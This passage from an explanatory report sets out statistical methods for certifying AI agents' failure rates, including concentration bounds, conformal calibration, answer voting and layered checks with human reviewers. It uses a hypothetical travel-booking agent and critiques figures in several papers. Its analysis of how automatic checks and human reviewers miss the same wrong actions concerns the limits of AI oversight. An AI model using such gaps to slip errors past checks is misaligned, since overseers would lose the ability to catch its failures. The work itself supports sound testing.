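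The tool's estimates have been close to exact counts. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, they were within 1 percent of the true probabilities. For robustness to typing errors, the tool estimated 94.44 and 93.94 percent when the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84. These results are good evidence that it can estimate ordinary failure rates, but hardly evidence that it can certify a limit of 10⁻⁹, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is a million times larger than that limit.

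An extension called gRoMA covers a whole class by repeating the procedure on a random sample of inputs and averaging the results. It uses only inputs that the network classified correctly before any alteration, so a detector that missed one pedestrian in 20 under perfect conditions could get an excellent score.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system. They set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They call the example a structured proof of concept, and it contains no measured failure rates. The limit is per hour, but RoMA gives a probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a developer would have to work out how failures on single images combine into a failure to brake.

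The sample size is also a problem. The scheme's margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. That is half a billion times as many as the 4.6 billion runs in a zero-failure test.

Moving from altered images to office jobs is harder still, because the travel agent does not choose from a fixed list of classes, and after its first search, each input depends on what it did before. An agent can also be stable under small changes and still fail every time, as it would if it misread 3/4 as 4 March however the manager worded the request. Testing agents on office jobs against the authority's limit would need a different tool, such as an ordinary binomial test on complete jobs.

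### Concentration bounds

Hoeffding's inequality belongs to a family called concentration bounds, which limit how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Setting this to 5 percent gives t = √(ln 20 ÷ 2n), or about √(1.5 ÷ n). For the vendor's 300 jobs, t is 7.1 percentage points. Six failures are an observed rate of 2 percent, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.1 percent, compared with about 4 percent from the exact binomial bound.

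The gap is this wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest possible variation in results, which occurs when half the jobs fail. A refinement called the empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variation instead.

| Method, at 95% confidence | 6 failures in 300 jobs | 60 failures in 3,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Exact binomial | 3.9% | 2.5% |

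For pass-or-fail results, the vendor has no reason to use either concentration bound, because the exact bound also assumes independent jobs and is tighter. Concentration bounds are useful when each job gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its budget that the agent wasted.

In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang apply these bounds to agents. They ran Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and counted an output as unsafe if it failed to compile, caused an error or used a forbidden function. They also tested ChatGPT-Agent on web-browsing tasks, where leaking private data or visiting an unauthorised site counted as unsafe. The unsafe share was 14.2 percent for coding and 8.9 percent for browsing.

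For the coding tasks, the paper reports an upper bound of 17.1 percent from Hoeffding's inequality and 15.7 percent from the empirical Bernstein inequality. But with 1,200 results, the paper's formulas both give about 18.1 percent, and the exact binomial bound is about 16 percent. The reported advantage of the newer bounds is therefore doubtful.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses past results to predict a limit for the next one. Suppose the vendor has recorded how far each of 99 trips went over budget. If the next trip comes from the same mix of jobs, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 by overspend, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 lowest. The vendor can therefore predict with 95 percent probability that the next trip's overspend will be no more than the 95th lowest of the 99 recorded.

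This calculation works for any distribution of overspends. It requires only that the past and future trips are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 trips is equally likely. A new model or a new kind of customer can break that condition.

The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 trips the vendor might have recorded. For about one set in 40, the next trip would have less than a 90 percent chance of staying within the limit. The 95 percent is also an average over types of trip, so group trips might exceed the limit often if simple trips rarely do. A certificate instead bounds the long-run failure rate with a stated confidence.

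Conformal calibration gives little information when the only recorded results are 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The formula in Zhang and Kang takes the smallest value that is at least as high as 95 percent of past results. If 14.2 percent of results are failures, that value is 1, which predicts only that the next job will either pass or fail. Zhang and Kang report a conformal bound of 15.4 percent for these tasks, but the formula cannot produce that number from pass-or-fail labels.

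They also describe an online version, which recalculates the limit from the latest 100 results and smooths the changes. Its guarantee is only approximate when results depend on one another. A vendor could use it to notice when overspending starts to rise, but would still need a separate test for a certificate.

### Agreement between repeated answers

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) combines conformal calibration with repeated sampling. The tester asks a model each question, say, ten times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. A person then checks the most common answer to each of 50 to 100 questions. The "reliability level" is the number of questions on which that answer was right, divided by one more than the number of questions.

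If the most frequent answer is right on 95 of 100 questions, the reliability level is 95 ÷ 101, or 94.1 percent. The exact binomial method gives a lower bound on accuracy of only 89.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The reliability level is higher because it is essentially an estimate of accuracy with a very small deduction. If the true accuracy is 90 percent, a test of 100 questions will give a reliability level above 90 percent about 45 percent of the time.

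Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a guaranteed lower bound. The underlying theorem's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and applies only to a target that the tester chooses in advance. It does not cover the reliability level, because the tester reads that level off the results.

If the most frequent answer is not right often enough to meet the chosen target, the method returns a set of the two or more most frequent answers, which should contain a right one. With a target of 90 percent, GPT-4.1's answer sets contained a right answer for 95.6 percent of school mathematics problems and 97.6 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They missed the target on academic multiple-choice questions (83.8 percent), film recommendations (79.2 percent) and programming (70.7 percent).

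Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions the model cannot answer. On 26.8 percent of the programming problems, none of 20 attempts worked. In theory, such a problem requires an answer set of unlimited size, which amounts to no guarantee, but the experiments used sets of at most two answers. Among questions that the model got right at least once, the sets succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on every benchmark, but a buyer cannot use that figure because nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

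Agreement between samples shows that a model is consistent, but consistency helps only if the model is usually right. If a single answer is right with probability p above one half and the samples are independent, the chance that the most frequent answer is wrong after K samples is at most e^(−2K(p − ½)²). If p is below one half and most of the wrong answers agree, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the travel agent wrongly reads 3/4 as 4 March in 80 percent of runs. One run has a 20 percent chance of getting the date right, but a vote of ten runs has only about a 2 percent chance.

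Mouzouni recognises this danger and relies on human checkers to mark such answers as wrong. The certification therefore comes entirely from their checks, and the repeated sampling only changes which answer they check.

All the experiments used single questions, and most had answers that a program could compare. Two good itineraries for the same team may have no flight or hotel in common, so the vote could split among acceptable trips and a bad one could win. The vendor also cannot let the agent buy ten sets of tickets. The vendor could ask for ten plans before any payment and vote on narrow points such as the date, but the later steps would still need a separate test.

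### Certifying only the jobs an agent accepts

A vendor can also lower the failure rate by letting the agent decline jobs. The certificate then covers only the jobs the agent accepts, so the buyer needs to know how many it accepts.

Suppose the vendor runs the agent on 1,000 jobs, and before each one the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The vendor lets it finish every job regardless of the rating, so reviewers can see how the agent would have performed at each confidence threshold. An accepted job saves the firm $30, and a failure costs it $400.

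| Lowest confidence accepted | Jobs accepted | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6.3% | $10,000 |
| 70 | 800 | 16 | 2% | 3.0% | $17,600 |
| 90 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | $13,400 |
| 97 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.4% | $5,600 |

Only the threshold of 90 meets a limit of 2 percent. The stricter threshold has a lower observed failure rate but a higher upper bound, because it leaves fewer jobs in the test. The firm would save the most at a threshold of 70, which does not meet the limit.

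The vendor cannot simply pick the row that passes, because trying four thresholds gives it four chances to pass. If it calculates all four bounds at 98.75 percent confidence to allow for this, the bound for the third row rises to about 2.2 percent and the agent fails. The vendor would do better to choose a threshold from these results and then test it on new jobs.

How much declining jobs lowers the failure rate depends on how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. In the example, the less confident half of the jobs contains 46 of the 50 failures. If the travel agent instead rated a success above a failure only 57 percent of the time, like the most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA tests, declining the less confident half would lower the failure rate only from 5 to about 4.1 percent. This calculation assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal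 width for successes and failures.

The confidence rating also has to come early enough to be useful. The agents in those tests gave their ratings at the end of the task, when an agent booking travel would already have bought the tickets. Systematic mistakes are hard to screen out at any stage, because an agent that misreads a date may have no reason to doubt its reading.

Rautenberg and Schippkus propose a procedure that can also abstain. A model attempts the same task several times, a second model judges each attempt, and the procedure returns an attempt that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts none, the procedure reports failure. They tested it on three tasks in which a small model had to find a particular word in a text. The results matched their formulas, which assume that all attempts are independent.

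More attempts help if every job has the same chance of success, but they can do harm if some jobs are much harder than others. Suppose the travel agent always succeeds on 95 percent of jobs and always fails on the rest, and the judge accepts 90 percent of good attempts and 10 percent of bad ones. With one attempt per job, 0.6 percent of the accepted jobs are failures. With up to three attempts, the share is 1.4 percent, and with up to ten it is 3.3 percent, because each retry gives the judge another chance to accept a bad trip.

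### Several agents and a vote

Instead of declining difficult jobs, a vendor could have several agents do each job and take the majority answer. If three agents each err 5 percent of the time, independently, at least two of them err with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote is therefore wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. It is wrong less often if the agents make different mistakes, because no wrong answer then gets a majority and the job can go to a person.

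Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago by having separate teams write several versions of a program. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Although the teams had worked separately, many of them had difficulty with the same inputs.

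Butler and Finelli considered this objection decisive for very low failure rates. Several mediocre versions can together have a calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ if they are assumed to fail independently. But measuring whether they fail together rarely enough takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system, so the calculated rate depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

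Language models are likely to have the same problem, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

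Repeated samples from a single model share even more mistakes. In Mouzouni's experiments, GPT-4.1 got 21.2 percent of the academic multiple-choice questions wrong with one sample and 20 percent wrong with a vote of twenty samples. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Researchers at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make the most ambitious claim for voting. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) say their system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, a rate that Motorola made famous as a manufacturing standard.

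The system divides a job into small actions that each have one correct output, such as extracting the items on an invoice. Five inexpensive models carry out each action, a program groups similar answers, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. If the models disagree too much, the system adds more models, up to thirteen. Patel and colleagues describe using it to check financial documents, route customer complaints and analyse contracts.

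However, they did not observe the rate of 3.4 errors per million in a large enough test. Showing such a rate at 95 percent confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error, and they do not report how many they tested. According to an appendix, they calculated the error rates from the binomial formula, using an error rate of 5 percent for each model. For thirteen independent models, that formula actually gives about one error per million.

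Patel and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models always err together. The correlation was 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 when they varied a setting that makes its answers more random, and about 0.08 between models from different companies. Their formula for correlated errors imagines that all the models share one outcome in a fraction ρ of cases and err independently in the rest:

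error rate = (1 − ρ) × independent error rate + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one model. The table applies the formula with p at 5 percent.

| Correlation | Three models | Thirteen models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.18 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.42 | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Even at the lowest measured correlation, thirteen models would make about 4,000 errors per million actions. The exact figure depends on how the errors are correlated. A beta-binomial model, in which some actions are harder than others, gives about 1,900 for the same correlation, which is still more than 500 times the claimed rate.

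Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system would tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. Their expression for this limit seems to be inverted, because it gives the share of cases in which errors must be independent. Solving their formula with thirteen models gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

Another difficulty is that the published algorithm stops voting once 60 percent of the answers agree, so three matching wrong answers out of five can settle a vote without any extra models. Even if the system always added models after a 3–2 vote and errors were fully independent, wrong majorities of 4–1 or 5–0 would occur about 30 times per million actions. The program that groups similar answers could also count "4 March" and "4 April" as the same answer.

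Voting can still be useful at ordinary failure rates. Three different models could reduce a 5 percent failure rate to 1.1 percent, and the vendor could test the three-model system on complete jobs without assuming anything about how the models' errors are correlated. But voting is poorly suited to open-ended work, and Patel and colleagues list tasks without an objectively correct answer as a limitation. Thirteen models could vote on the date of a conference, but a vote on whether to ask the manager before spending €6,000 would mainly show which choice the models tend to make.

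### Certifying the whole arrangement

A buyer is affected by the failures that get past the agent, its permissions, the automatic checks and any human reviewer, so it makes sense to certify all of these together. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single safeguard is enough, because different dangers become visible at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting patients undisturbed.

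One layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot moves. Another uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified for the current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The last layer controls the robot's movements as they happen. Each layer guarantees, with a stated probability, the conditions that the next one assumes.

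Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single safeguard that made all three checks at the right times would still contain the three layers. Their claim that three layers are necessary is therefore partly a matter of definition, but the advice to check at each stage is sound. For the travel agent, a program could compare the plan with company policy, confirm prices and calendars just before booking, and inspect each payment.

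When all the layers have to work, Bensalem and colleagues calculate the probability of success with the chain rule, which multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given the first, and so on. A tester who knows only each layer's own failure rate can still bound the total failure rate, which is at most their sum. Layers that fail on 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent of jobs fail on no more than 2 percent together, however their failures are correlated. This bound is only slightly higher than the 1.99 percent total that independent failures would give.

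Correlation between failures matters much more when harm occurs only if every layer fails. Suppose the travel agent makes a wrong booking on 2 percent of jobs, an automatic check misses 10 percent of wrong bookings, and a human reviewer misses 20 percent.

| How the reviewer does on bookings that the check missed | Wrong bookings that get through |
|---|---|
| Misses 20%, as on other wrong bookings | 0.04% of jobs |
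| Misses 60%, because these are harder to notice | 0.12% of jobs |
| Misses all of them | 0.2% of jobs |

The vendor can claim only the last figure unless it has evidence of how often the reviewer catches the wrong bookings that the check misses. This evidence is hard to collect. If the vendor plants 100 wrong bookings and the check misses ten, only those ten can be used to measure the reviewer. Even if the reviewer catches eight of them, the vendor can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that the reviewer misses half of all such bookings.

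Each separate bound needs a higher confidence level than the total, as with the limits on a grader's accuracy. For 95 percent confidence in a total made from three bounds, the vendor can calculate each bound at about 98.3 percent confidence, even if the measurements are correlated.

For moderate failure rates, it is simpler to test the agent, the checks and the reviewer together. If 149 representative jobs go through all three without producing an unusable trip, the buyer has evidence that the failure rate is at most 2 percent, without needing to know how their failures are correlated. This works as well for open-ended jobs as for narrow ones, provided the buyer and vendor can agree on what counts as a failure. Separate bounds are more useful for rare disasters, where a hard limit on the company card may support a stronger claim than any practical test of the agent.

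People are the least stable part of such an arrangement. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people overseeing many automated decisions catch a limited share of the errors and tend to trust the machine too much. A reviewer who knows about the test may also read itineraries more carefully than usual. The certificate should therefore state the reviewer's working conditions, such as 20 itineraries a day with ten minutes for each. If the firm then has the same person review 100 a day, it needs a new test even if the agent hasn't changed.
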